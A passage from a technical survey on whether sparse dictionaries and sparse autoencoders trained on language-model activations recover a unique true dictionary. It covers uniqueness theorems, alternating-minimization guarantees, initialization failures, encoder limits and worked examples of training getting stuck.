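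Garfinkle and Hillar show that stability of this kind is typical. If the supports are rich enough and there are enough codes on each, drawing the dictionary entries and coefficients from continuous distributions gives a stable dictionary with probability one. But C₁ can still be large, and no efficient method is known for computing it in general. Another version of the theorem covers the dictionary that minimises the average number of nonzero coefficients, so some codes can have more than k.

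When B has too many atoms, the theorem still guarantees that part of A is present. Let r be the number of supports that contain each atom, assumed to be the same for all atoms. Then B contains approximate copies of at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

atoms of A, as long as this number is positive. In the grid example r = 2, so a learned dictionary with 18 atoms instead of 16 must contain at least 14 of the true ones. With circular supports, r equals k, and the guarantee is much weaker. For m = 4096 and k = 40, each surplus atom removes 39 atoms from the guarantee, which disappears after 105 surplus atoms, or 2.6 percent of the dictionary. A learner might recover more than this, but the theorem does not ensure it.

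### Can a smaller dictionary give the same data?

These theorems hold k fixed, but a different dictionary might have fewer atoms and use more of them at a time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a limit on this exchange. Suppose A explains the data exactly with m atoms and non-negative k-sparse codes. Another exact dictionary B has m′ atoms and non-negative k′-sparse codes. Both dictionaries satisfy the lower half of the RIP, with A at order 2k and B at order 2k′, so that their sparse codes are unique and stable. If the codes of A are rich enough, then

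- k′ cannot be smaller than k.
- If m′ = m and k′ = k, then B is A with its atoms reordered.
- If m′ is smaller than m, then k′ is at least 2k.

A dictionary with even one fewer atom must therefore use at least twice as many atoms for some input. The theorem does not cover the case where B has more atoms than A and k′ is at least k. Uniqueness requires restrictions in that case, because we could add an atom to A that no code uses.

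This theorem requires richer data than Garfinkle and Hillar's does. Every set of k atoms must occur as a support, and no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces can contain all the codes on a support. When k is greater than 1, no finite data set can satisfy this condition, because finitely many codes always lie on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore assumes an unlimited supply of inputs and doesn't give a sufficient sample size.

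The proof matches each atom of A with a different atom of B. For any one support of A, the codes whose data can be written using a given support of B form a subspace. B has finitely many supports, so by richness one of these subspaces must contain every possible code on the support of A. The span of any k atoms of A therefore lies inside the span of some k′ atoms of B. In particular, each atom of A has a k′-sparse code in B. The proof links each atom of A to the atoms of B that this code uses, which are called its neighbours.

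Suppose that k′ is less than 2k. Any group of up to 2k atoms of A is linearly independent, so it has at least as many neighbours as members. A group of up to k atoms fits within a single support of B, so it has at most k′ ≤ 2k − 1 neighbours. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts imply that every group, however large, has at least as many neighbours as members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each atom of A can then be paired with a different neighbour, so B has at least m atoms.

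The step from small groups to large ones works by contradiction. If some group has fewer neighbours than members, a smallest such group must have more than 2k members. Peng and colleagues connect its members into a tree in which each edge joins two atoms that share a neighbour, with a different neighbour for each edge. A connected part of this tree with 2k edges has 2k + 1 atoms, which we can colour black and white so that every edge joins one of each. The less common colour has at most k atoms, but these touch all 2k edges and so have at least 2k neighbours, which contradicts the limit of 2k − 1.

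The factor of two cannot be improved in general. Let b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let A consist of the six atoms (bᵢ + bⱼ)/√2, one for each pair. If the data lie on the six lines through these atoms, A explains them with k = 1, and the dictionary {b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄} explains them with k′ = 2. Both fit the data exactly, so the choice between them depends on whether we prefer fewer atoms or fewer nonzero coefficients per data point.

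For most dictionaries, removing many atoms costs much more than a factor of two. Peng and colleagues show that for almost every A with rich codes, an exact dictionary with m′ atoms, where m′ is greater than d, needs

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m′)/m

For 4096 atoms in 768 dimensions, a dictionary with one eighth fewer atoms would need at least 97 atoms to reconstruct some inputs, and one with a quarter fewer would need at least 193. If k = 40, the factor of two alone gives a lower bound of 80. These bounds apply to exact reconstruction, but Peng and colleagues also prove a recovery principle for smaller dictionaries that fit the data only approximately.

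### Geometric conditions

Far fewer samples are needed when the dictionary is complete, meaning that it has as many atoms as dimensions and the atoms are linearly independent. Cohen and Gillis prove that on the order of m³/(m − k)² vectors are enough, provided that they are well spread among the subspaces spanned by m − 1 atoms. This bound no longer depends on the number of possible supports, and it grows only in proportion to m if a fixed share of the coefficients, say 10 percent, is zero.

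Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ₁-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, use a different criterion for complete dictionaries. Among all exact factorisations whose coefficient rows have an L1 norm of 1, they choose the dictionary with the smallest volume, |det A|. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the true codes, with its rows scaled in this way. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, state the condition for uniqueness as an inequality:

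‖Zᵀv‖₁ ≥ ‖v‖ for every vector v

with equality only when v has at most one nonzero entry. The vector Zᵀv is a mixture of the coefficient rows, with weights v. The condition therefore means that mixing the coefficients of different atoms always makes them less sparse, as measured by the L1 norm.

In the two-atom example with 1-sparse codes, ‖Zᵀv‖₁ equals |v₁| + |v₂|, which is greater than ‖v‖ unless v lies along an axis, so the condition holds and the two lines determine the dictionary. With independent Gaussian coefficients and unlimited data, ‖Zᵀv‖₁ equals ‖v‖ in every direction, so the condition fails. This is expected, because the data form a round cloud with no preferred directions.

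Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the approach to overcomplete dictionaries. They minimise a weighted sum of the L1 norms of the coefficient rows plus a dictionary volume term. For codes with random supports and Gaussian coefficients, they prove that this criterion identifies the dictionary with high probability from a sample of order (m²/d) log(m²/d). For m = 4096 atoms in d = 768 dimensions, that is about 218,000 vectors times a constant that depends on the codes' sparsity.

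This is far fewer than 10⁹⁸, but the guarantee is narrower. Hillar and Sommer rule out every other dictionary with m atoms and k-sparse codes. Sun and Huang show only that no other dictionary scores as well on their criterion, so their result does not cover methods that minimise something else, such as the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE.

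## Can a practical algorithm find that dictionary?

Sun and Huang's theorem identifies the dictionary with the best score on their criterion, but we still need a way to compute it. In *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2014), Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues note that learning sparse codes is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm can succeed on all data unless P = NP. Theorists therefore study easier data, in which random sparse codes combine atoms that overlap only slightly. Even then, most guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries require a starting dictionary that is already close to the true one.

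### Why the search can get stuck

Each half of the problem can be solved by itself. If we know the codes, finding the dictionary is a least-squares problem. If we know the dictionary, finding the codes with the smallest L1 norm is a convex problem. In a convex problem, the objective halfway between two candidate solutions is never higher than the average of its values at those two, so every local minimum is global.

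Learning the dictionary and the codes together is not a convex problem. Suppose the data lie on two perpendicular lines, along a₁ and a₂. The dictionaries (a₁, a₂) and (a₂, a₁) both fit perfectly with 1-sparse codes. Halfway between them, both columns equal (a₁ + a₂)/2, and no code can reproduce a₁. The straight path from one perfect dictionary to the other therefore passes through worse ones.

Schnass (2015) points out in *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* that, for a dictionary of m atoms, every local optimum has 2ᵐ·m! − 1 equivalents with reordered or reversed atoms. With 4096 atoms, there are more than 10¹⁴²⁵² equivalents. They all count as the same answer, but a random start is about equally far from very many of them. Two learned atoms may then move toward the same true atom and leave another true atom without a match.

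### Is the true dictionary a local minimum?

We can first ask whether an algorithm would stay at the true dictionary if it reached it. A dictionary is locally identifiable if it gives the objective function a lower value than every other dictionary close enough to it, apart from changes of sign. Gribonval and Schnass studied local identifiability for complete dictionaries in 2010. Their objective function was the total L1 norm of the codes, subject to unit-length atoms and exact reconstruction.

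Two perpendicular atoms are enough to show the idea. Tilt a₁ toward a₂ by a small angle θ. To reproduce the same data, the coefficient z₂ must change to z₂ − z₁ tan θ, while z₁ hardly changes. In data vectors where a₂ was inactive, it now has a nonzero coefficient, which raises the L1 norm by about |z₁θ|. Where a₂ was already active, the norm rises or falls by that amount, depending on the signs. Every small tilt of a₁ therefore raises the total if

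Σ |z₁| over data with z₂ = 0 is greater than |Σ z₁ sign(z₂)| over data with z₂ ≠ 0

If the signs are random, the terms on the right mostly cancel, so the condition holds as long as a₁ is active without a₂ reasonably often. For the round Gaussian cloud, a₂ is always active, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition fails.

Dorrell derives similar conditions for the L1 objective with non-negative codes, the problem an L1-trained SAE approximates. For example, two atoms that are never inactive at the same time cannot both be optimal if they point in very similar directions. When Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on data of this kind, the atoms were stable only when the condition held.

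Agarwal and colleagues describe later work on overcomplete dictionaries and noise. Geng, Wang and Wright proved that an incoherent overcomplete dictionary is a local minimum with high probability for k up to order √d. For dictionaries of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues study, this result requires on the order of m⁵k/d² data vectors, or about 2 × 10¹³ for m = 4096 atoms, d = 768 dimensions and k = 10. Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach allowed noise and proved that a local minimum exists near the true dictionary.

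None of these results rules out other local minima. In the earlier example with three lines, the perfect dictionary and the one where the algorithm got stuck are both local minima of the reconstruction error. So we also need to know the true dictionary's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to it.

### Alternating minimization

Alternating minimization fits the codes with the dictionary fixed, then the dictionary with the codes fixed, and repeats. Its many versions differ in how they do these two steps. The method of optimal directions (MOD) updates all atoms together by least squares, while K-SVD updates them one at a time, fitting each to the part of the data that the other atoms leave unexplained.

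Agarwal and colleagues analysed a version close to MOD. It starts with a dictionary and a bound ε on the error of its atoms, and each round has four steps:

1. For each data vector, find the code with the smallest L1 norm that reconstructs the vector to within ε.
2. Set every coefficient of size 9kε or less to zero.
3. With these codes fixed, choose the dictionary that minimises the total squared reconstruction error.
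4. Rescale the atoms to unit length, reduce ε by a fixed factor, and repeat.

Their theorem requires the dictionary to have the RIP of order 2k with a constant below 0.1. The dictionary must also not stretch any vector by more than γ√(m/d), for some constant γ, which prevents too many atoms from pointing in similar directions. The supports must be uniformly random sets of k atoms, with k at most of order d^(1/6), and the nonzero coefficients must be independent draws from one bounded distribution. The number of data vectors must be at least of order m² log m, or higher if the coefficients can be very large. Each starting atom must lie within 1/(2592k²) of its true atom, up to sign.

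With high probability, the bound on the error then falls by at least half in every round. After 20 rounds, it is less than a millionth of its initial value. The algorithm can reuse the same data in every round, so it can reach any desired accuracy by running more rounds, without a larger sample.

### Why one round reduces the error

The case k = 1 is the simplest. If the data lie on lines at 0, 80 and 100 degrees and the starting atoms are each 10 degrees off, at 10, 70 and 110 degrees, each line is closest to a different atom. The first step assigns all the data on a line to its closest atom, and the least-squares step then moves that atom exactly onto the line, so one round is enough.

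For larger k, the codes contain errors. Small errors in the atoms have the same effect as noise in the data, and the RIP limits how much noise can change a sparse code. Agarwal and colleagues show that if every atom is within ε of the true one, every coefficient is wrong by at most 9kε. An atom outside the true support therefore gets a coefficient no larger than 9kε, which step 2 removes.

Now let X be the matrix of data vectors, Z the matrix of true codes and Ẑ the matrix of estimated codes. The least-squares dictionary is XẐ⁺, where Ẑ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Ẑ. Since X = AZ and ẐẐ⁺ is the identity matrix, the error of this dictionary is

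XẐ⁺ − A = A(Z − Ẑ)Ẑ⁺

Each column of (Z − Ẑ)Ẑ⁺ describes the error in one atom. One entry in the column changes only the length of that atom, and step 4 corrects it. The other entries mix in different atoms, which is more serious. But with random supports, any other atom appears in only about k/m of the data vectors that contain the first one, so it has little influence. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixing entries have a combined length of at most 1968k²/√m times the largest coefficient error. Multiplying this by the coefficient error of 9kε and the maximum stretch of γ√(m/d) gives

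new error ≤ 17,712 γk³ε/√d

before rescaling. The error therefore shrinks when k³ is small compared with √d, which is why the theorem limits k to order d^(1/6).

The constants are far too large for practical use. The theorem's final form requires 25,050γk³/√d to be less than one half. Since γ is at least 1 for any dictionary with at least as many atoms as dimensions, even k = 1 would require more than 2.5 billion dimensions. Without the constants, the condition would still limit k to about d^(1/6), which is about 3 for d = 768.

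In experiments, the method worked far outside these limits. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, k = 3 and about 7,900 data vectors. The starting dictionary had an error of 0.56, measured as the sine of the largest angle between a learned atom and its true atom. This is more than ten thousand times the error the theorem allows, yet five rounds reduced it to about 10⁻⁶. In another test, a sample size proportional to m, rather than m² log m, was enough. But that test started from a randomly perturbed copy of the true dictionary, which is much easier than starting at random.

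### Finding a good start

We can get a starting dictionary without knowing the true one by looking for data vectors that share an atom. The inner product of two data vectors Az and Az′ is the sum of zᵢz′ⱼaᵢᵀaⱼ over their active atoms. If all nonzero coefficients are 1 or −1, a shared atom contributes 1 or −1. The other pairs of atoms, of which there are about k², typically contribute 1/√d each in magnitude. With random signs, they add up to about k/√d, which is 0.36 for k = 10 and d = 768 but 1.4 for k = 40. A shared atom is therefore easy to detect only when k is well below √d.

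Arora, Ge and Moitra turned this idea into an algorithm. It builds a graph connecting pairs of data vectors with large inner products, then looks for groups of vectors that share an atom. The groups overlap, since each vector contains k atoms and therefore belongs to k groups. Within a group, one atom occurs in every vector and the others occur only occasionally, so the main direction of the group is close to the shared atom.

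Agarwal and colleagues combine alternating minimization with either their own earlier clustering method or the method of Arora, Ge and Moitra. Both combinations recover the dictionary without a prior estimate of it, but they require very sparse codes. With the clustering method, k can be at most of order d^(1/9) and m^(1/8), which are about 2.1 and 2.8 for 4096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The Arora, Ge and Moitra method gives a starting error of order k/√m, which is small enough if k is at most of order m^(1/6), or 4 in this example. The separate limit of d^(1/6) on k still applies.

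Clustering also requires comparing all pairs of data vectors. With m² vectors, about 17 million in the example, there are 1.4 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Modern hardware can compute that many inner products, so the limit on k is probably the greater obstacle for language-model activations.

### Guarantees for other methods

Complete dictionaries are easier to find because they have an inverse. If X = AZ and A is invertible, then Z = A⁻¹X, so every row of Z is a combination of the rows of X. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) searches for the sparsest such combinations by solving a series of linear programs, and needs no starting dictionary. Sun, Qu and Wright later gave a method that works from any starting point and allows k to be proportional to d. Neither approach carries over directly to overcomplete dictionaries, because the m rows of Z cannot all be combinations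 of the d rows of X.

Even when the dictionary is complete, not every method is guaranteed to work from a random start. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a method similar to MOD in *Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning*. Their guarantee requires a sufficiently accurate starting point, as Christie, Moscoso and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Atom Refinement*.

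For overcomplete dictionaries, Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra (2015) analysed updates simple enough for a network of neurons to perform. The updates allow a starting error of order 1/log m, where m is the number of atoms, and the paper also gives a procedure for finding such a start. In the same year, Schnass analysed a method that replaces L1 minimisation with a simpler rule. For each data vector, the method selects the k atoms whose inner products with it are largest in absolute value. It then replaces each atom with the average of the vectors for which that atom was selected, with signs adjusted to match. The starting error can be of order 1/√(log m), which is about 20 degrees for 4096 atoms, ignoring constants.

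Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, originally claimed convergence from a random start, but they acknowledge in an erratum to the 2019 version that this claim was wrong. The corrected theorem requires every entry of the starting dictionary to be within 1/(4000M²k) of its true value, where M is an upper bound on the size of the coefficients. From such a start, the rest of the result still holds. The bound on the largest error in any entry shrinks to 7/8 of its previous value each round, and k can be of order √d.

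A condition on the start is necessary here. The theorem assumes that no entry of A is larger than 1/(2000M²k), so a dictionary whose entries are all close to zero is within about that distance of A and of every reordering of A. If every start within that distance converged to A, this one would also have to converge to every reordering, which is impossible. The corrected theorem halves the distance and assumes that the atoms differ enough for a start to be close to only one ordering. The constants are again so severe that even k = 2 requires more than 16 million dimensions, because a unit-length atom has at least one entry of size 1/√d or more.

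In the table, ε is the target error, R is the current bound on the error of any entry, and all limits omit constants. "Incoherent" means that the dictionary has mutual coherence of order 1/√d.

| Result | Dictionary | Largest k | Required start | Data vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Complete | √d | None | d log d for unique codes |
| Sun, Qu and Wright | Complete | d | Any | Polynomial in d |
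| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Overcomplete, incoherent | Near √d, at most m^(2/5) | None; uses clustering | m² log(1/ε) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Overcomplete, with the RIP | d^(1/6) | Atoms within 1/k² | m² log m |
| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra | Overcomplete, incoherent | √d/log d | Atoms within 1/log m | Similar to Schnass's result |
| Schnass (2015) | Overcomplete, incoherent | d/log m | Atoms within 1/√(log m) | (m log m)/ε² |
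| Chatterji and Bartlett, corrected | Overcomplete, incoherent, small entries | √d | Entries within 1/k | (m/(kR²)) log(dm) per round |

Spielman and colleagues' sample size is the number of samples that makes the codes unique. The limits on k for the two complete-dictionary methods and for Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra's method come from Chatterji and Bartlett's review of earlier work.

### What can go wrong from a random start

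A random start meets none of these conditions for overcomplete dictionaries. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4096 random atoms is typically about 82 degrees from a random direction. A random start could still succeed, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In 2014, Schnass still thought that all local minima of the L1 and K-SVD criteria might be equivalent (*Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*).

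Four years later, Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, found wrong dictionaries where an alternating algorithm gets stuck. The test dictionary had 48 atoms in 32 dimensions and a coherence of only 0.18. The data were 2-sparse with a little noise. The algorithm was given the correct number of atoms and the correct k, and it received 20,000 new vectors in each of 25 rounds. In ten runs from random starts, it never found all 48 atoms; it found 46 in four runs and 44 in the other six.

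For every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one correct atom twice and one atom halfway between the two missing ones. For example, it might contain a₁ twice and a merged atom along a₂ + a₃. Data vectors with a₂ but not a₃ pull the merged atom toward a₂, and those with a₃ but not a₂ pull it equally strongly toward a₃, so it stays in the middle. Both copies of a₁ stay where they are because they fit the data that contain a₁. Schnass sketched a proof that such dictionaries are stable. In the revised version, Pali and Schnass (2018) say only that stable wrong solutions "seem to exist".

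This problem is hard to detect in advance because two starting atoms can be perpendicular to each other while both are 45 degrees from the same true atom. By the end of training, however, the duplicates are easy to see, and the part of the data that the merged atom fails to explain points along a₂ − a₃. Schnass used this unexplained part to choose a replacement for one of the duplicates. In experiments on synthetic data, the algorithm then always recovered the full dictionary.

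Schnass also proved that the algorithm can start far from the true dictionary if each starting atom is clearly closest to a different true atom. The cosine between a starting atom and its own true atom must exceed its cosines with the other true atoms by a factor of order (log m)^(3/2), which is about 24 for 4096 atoms. In simulations, the algorithm converged even when each starting atom was 76 degrees from its true atom, provided the errors were in random directions. Schnass's theorem covers only one round, but Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, prove full convergence for MOD and a related online method under a similar condition, even when some atoms occur much more often than others.

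Random starting atoms are rarely each closest to a different true atom. If each of 4,096 starting atoms is closest to a true atom chosen at random, about 1,500 true atoms will not be the closest match for any starting atom. Alternating methods usually do much better than this suggests, for reasons that existing theory does not fully explain. Schnass reports that they recover 90 to 100 percent of the atoms in synthetic data.

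### Recovering one atom at a time

Christie and colleagues prove that random starts can work if each run looks for only one atom. Their method starts with a random direction, averages the fraction 1/m of the data vectors whose inner products with that direction are largest, and uses the average as the next direction.

The proof assumes that the atoms are perpendicular, that all active coefficients equal 1, and that the data contain every possible support exactly once. Suppose the current direction is closer to a₁ than to a₂. For every selected vector that contains a₂ but not a₁, the data also include the vector with a₁ in place of a₂. That vector has a larger inner product with the current direction, so the method selects it too. The selected vectors therefore contain a₁ at least as often as a₂, and the next direction is at least as close to a₁ as to a₂. Christie and colleagues also prove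 that the closest atom's lead over the others grows. For fixed k and large m, every selected vector contains that atom after three steps, with high probability.

Each run finds one atom, determined by its random start. To recover all m atoms with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, the theorem requires m(log m + t) runs. For 4096 atoms and a probability of 95 percent, that is about 46,000 runs. In one experiment with 500 atoms, k = 3 and only 1 percent of the possible supports, the method found every atom after 3,235 runs. It also recovered overcomplete dictionaries of 300 atoms in as few as 30 dimensions, which the proof does not cover.

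The same authors compared methods that learn all atoms together, using 500 perpendicular atoms, k = 5 and 25,000 data vectors. Standard MOD, which solved for the codes fully before each dictionary update, failed completely from a random start. When it took a single step toward the codes before each update, it missed only 5 to 15 percent of the atoms, depending on the start. Combining five such runs and keeping the atoms that appeared consistently recovered all 500. Solving for the codes more accurately can therefore make learning worse when the dictionary is still mostly wrong.

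None of the theorems here guarantees that a standard alternating method will recover an overcomplete dictionary from a single random start, even if that dictionary is unique and the sample is large. The experiments suggest that such a run can find most of the atoms but miss different ones each time, which would explain only modest disagreement. In Schnass's experiment, any two runs that each found 44 of the 48 atoms must have shared at least 40 of the 48, or 83 percent, whereas Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared 30 percent of their latents. Either random starts do much worse on language-model activations than on synthetic data, or something else also makes SAEs disagree.

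## What has been proved about sparse autoencoders?

The guarantees for alternating minimization do not apply to SAEs. An SAE's encoder has its own weights and, with a ReLU, returns only non-negative codes. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, in small steps, from a random start. Even when the data determine a single dictionary, that dictionary may not minimise the SAE's loss. If it does, gradient descent still may not find it.

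### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the amortization gap is zero only if some setting of the encoder's weights gives an optimal code for every input and training finds that setting.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that, for an overcomplete dictionary, no linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every code with up to k nonzero entries, where k is at least 2. The dictionary in the proof satisfies the RIP, so a good solver could recover these codes.

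The proof compares ranks. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes Wx = WAz, so its outputs depend on the code through the m-by-m matrix M = WA. If only atom i is active, with coefficient 1, output i must be 1, so Mᵢᵢ = 1. If atoms i and j are both active with coefficient 1, output i must still be 1, so Mᵢᵢ + Mᵢⱼ = 1 and Mᵢⱼ = 0. This holds for every pair, so M is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But M is the product of an m-by-d matrix and a d-by-m matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is less than m.

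Adding a bias does not help. Output i must be zero when only atom j is active, so the bias cannot be positive. The diagonal entries of M must then be at least 1, and M still has rank m. TopK does not help either. When any k atoms are active, the k outputs the encoder keeps must equal the k coefficients, whatever their values, so M must again be the identity.

The theorem shows that some codes are wrong, but not how many. For a rough estimate, take 4096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, let k = 40 with every active coefficient equal to 1, and use the atoms themselves as encoder directions. The other active atoms add noise of about 0.23 to each output, so active atoms have outputs of about 1 ± 0.23 and the 4056 inactive atoms have outputs of about 0 ± 0.23. With so many inactive atoms, a few will have larger outputs than the weakest active ones, and about four of the 40 atoms that TopK selects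 will be wrong. With k = 10, the noise falls to 0.11 and TopK almost always selects the right atoms, though their coefficients are still off by about 11 percent.

O'Neill and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case. It is consistent with earlier theorems that a ReLU encoder starting near the true dictionary recovers most random sparse codes. It does not cover encoders that refine their estimate over several steps.

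They also tested how much the gap matters when the learner has to find both the dictionary and the codes. The data came from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions with k = 3. Sparse coding, which optimises the code of each data vector separately, produced codes that correlated over 10 percent better with the true ones than the SAE's did. Sparse coding and an encoder with an extra hidden layer both led to dictionaries about 10 percent better than the SAE's. A weak encoder can therefore distort the atoms as well as the codes. On GPT-2 small, the extra layer reduced the normalised reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active latents from 36 to 31.

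The amortization gap makes the uniqueness theorems harder to apply, because most of them assume codes that fit the data exactly. It does not necessarily make runs disagree, since two encoders could make the same errors.

### Does a TopK SAE meet the conditions for uniqueness?

Song and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.80 between TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and they use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to explain how such agreement is possible. Suppose two SAEs produce exactly k-sparse codes, reconstruct the data without error, and have dictionaries with a spark greater than 2k. If the data are rich enough, the theorem implies that the two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

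Song and colleagues derive the spark condition from a round-trip property, which is that decoding any k-sparse code z and then encoding the result gives z back. Suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ decode to the same data vector. The encoder returns only one code for that vector, and by the round-trip property this code equals both z and z′. The two codes are therefore the same, so the spark is greater than 2k. The round-trip property follows from zero reconstruction error and a second condition they call reachability, which is that every k-sparse vector is the code of some training input.

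Training can meet some of these premises exactly, but not all of them. TopK limits every code to k nonzero entries by construction. The spark condition is easy to meet, since almost every dictionary of 4096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769. Reachability cannot hold exactly, because there are infinitely many k-sparse vectors and only finitely many training inputs. Song and colleagues suggest approximating it with diverse data.

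The premise of zero reconstruction error is a bigger problem. No TopK SAE can meet it when the data come from an overcomplete dictionary with k of at least 2 and are rich enough for the uniqueness theorem. If a TopK SAE reconstructed such data perfectly, its codes would have to be the true ones, up to order and scale, but the rank argument shows that a one-pass encoder cannot return all those codes. The premises therefore contradict one another. An exact round trip is impossible for the same reason. Song and colleagues' implications are valid, but to explain agreement between real SAEs we need a theorem that allows for errors.

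To test how closely SAEs can recover the true atoms, they drew 16 random atoms in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 data vectors with k = 3 and Gaussian coefficients. The SAEs had the correct number of latents, and the TopK SAE also had the correct k. The average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms, after matching, was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Across five seeds, agreement between runs followed the same trend during training as recovery of the true atoms, and ended at similar values.

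The sample was larger than the 44,800 vectors that Hillar and Sommer's estimate requires in this case, so it was very likely large enough to determine the dictionary uniquely. The standard SAE still failed to recover it. Its score of 0.63 is little better than chance, because in only eight dimensions two unrelated random dictionaries of 16 atoms score roughly 0.6 after matching. The failure therefore very likely comes from the objective, the encoder or the optimisation rather than from the data.

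One likely cause is the sign of the coefficients. Half of the true coefficients were negative. A ReLU SAE needs two latents to represent an atom with both signs, but this SAE had only one per atom. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. On synthetic data with 4096 atoms, Nelson and colleagues raised the agreement between TopK runs from 0.61 to 0.94 by allowing negative codes.

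However, TopK can also have a large advantage when all the true coefficients are non-negative. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) generated such data from 1000 atoms in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. For 85 percent of the true atoms, the TopK SAE had an encoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The ReLU SAE had no match that close for any atom. Its best matches had an average similarity of 0.21, only slightly above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions.

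### When does the loss favour the true dictionary?

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple SAE that has no biases and uses each atom as its own encoder direction. When it has learned the true dictionary A, its code for x = Az is ReLU(AᵀAz). They show that this dictionary minimises the reconstruction error when the overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but even then the SAE's code can differ from the true code z.

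In one example from Cui and colleagues, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). They call this effect feature shrinking. The second coefficient is the largest in the true code but smaller than the first in the SAE's code, so someone reading the SAE's code would misjudge which feature was strongest. A better encoder would not help, because the second and third atoms mostly cancel and the amount that cancelled can't be recovered from x. The SAE's code already reproduces x exactly, with fewer atoms than the true code uses.

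In their second example, the encoder fails. Three atoms lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), missing two features, and the squared error of its reconstruction is a quarter of the squared length of x. Because the three atoms add up to zero, we can subtract 0.3 from every true coefficient without changing x. This gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs x exactly with two atoms and which a solver could have found, though the one-pass encoder did not.

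Neither problem occurs when only one atom is active. The output for that atom then equals its coefficient. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, the other outputs are zero or negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that, as the features become extremely sparse, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error and the SAE recovers the codes. They also state that the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are true atoms.

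The condition on inner products limits the size of the dictionary. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive inner products with one another. In 768 dimensions that is 1536 atoms, so the theorem cannot apply to a dictionary of 4096 atoms.

With a plain ReLU, uniqueness also fails at that limit. An example in two dimensions is the SAE with atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The ReLU splits each coordinate of x into a positive and a negative part, and the decoder puts the parts back together. The SAE still reproduces every x if we rotate all four atoms by 30 degrees. The same construction works in d dimensions with 2d atoms, so once an SAE has 2d latents, reconstruction error alone cannot determine its dictionary. An L1 penalty or a TopK rule is needed to favour the directions in which the codes are sparse. For example, under TopK with k = 1, only the unrotated atoms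 reproduce data that lie along the two axes.

Tang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simplified loss computed on each true atom by itself. The loss is zero whenever the SAE reproduces every atom, and an SAE with more latents than true atoms can do this in many ways. In one of their tests with four true atoms, the loss was close to zero even though none of the learned directions matched an atom.

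### Where can gradient descent get stuck?

The simplified loss also helps explain how training can go wrong. In any region of the weights where the same latents stay active for each atom, the activation function is linear. The loss there is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, but not convex in both together. Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex.

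In their worked example, the data lie along two perpendicular atoms, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. The SAE has two latents and keeps only the larger output. Latent 1 has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), while latent 2's encoder weights are all zero. Latent 1 outputs 1 for both a₁ and a₂, so the SAE reconstructs both as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½ each, or 1 in total.

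Small changes to the weights do not reduce the loss. With this encoder, the best reconstruction is the average of the two atoms, (½, ½). With this decoder, an output of 1 gives the closest available point to each atom. Latent 2 is never active, so it receives no gradient. Training stops at a loss of 1, although assigning one latent to each atom would reduce the loss to zero.

The example also shows how a seed can determine an atom. Suppose latent 1 points at any angle θ between a₁ and a₂, with matching encoder and decoder directions. The squared errors for the two atoms are then sin²θ and cos²θ, which add up to 1, so the loss is the same for every merged direction. Two runs could therefore stop with the same loss but with merged atoms that are far apart. If a₁ occurred more often than a₂, minimizing the loss would move the latent toward a₁.

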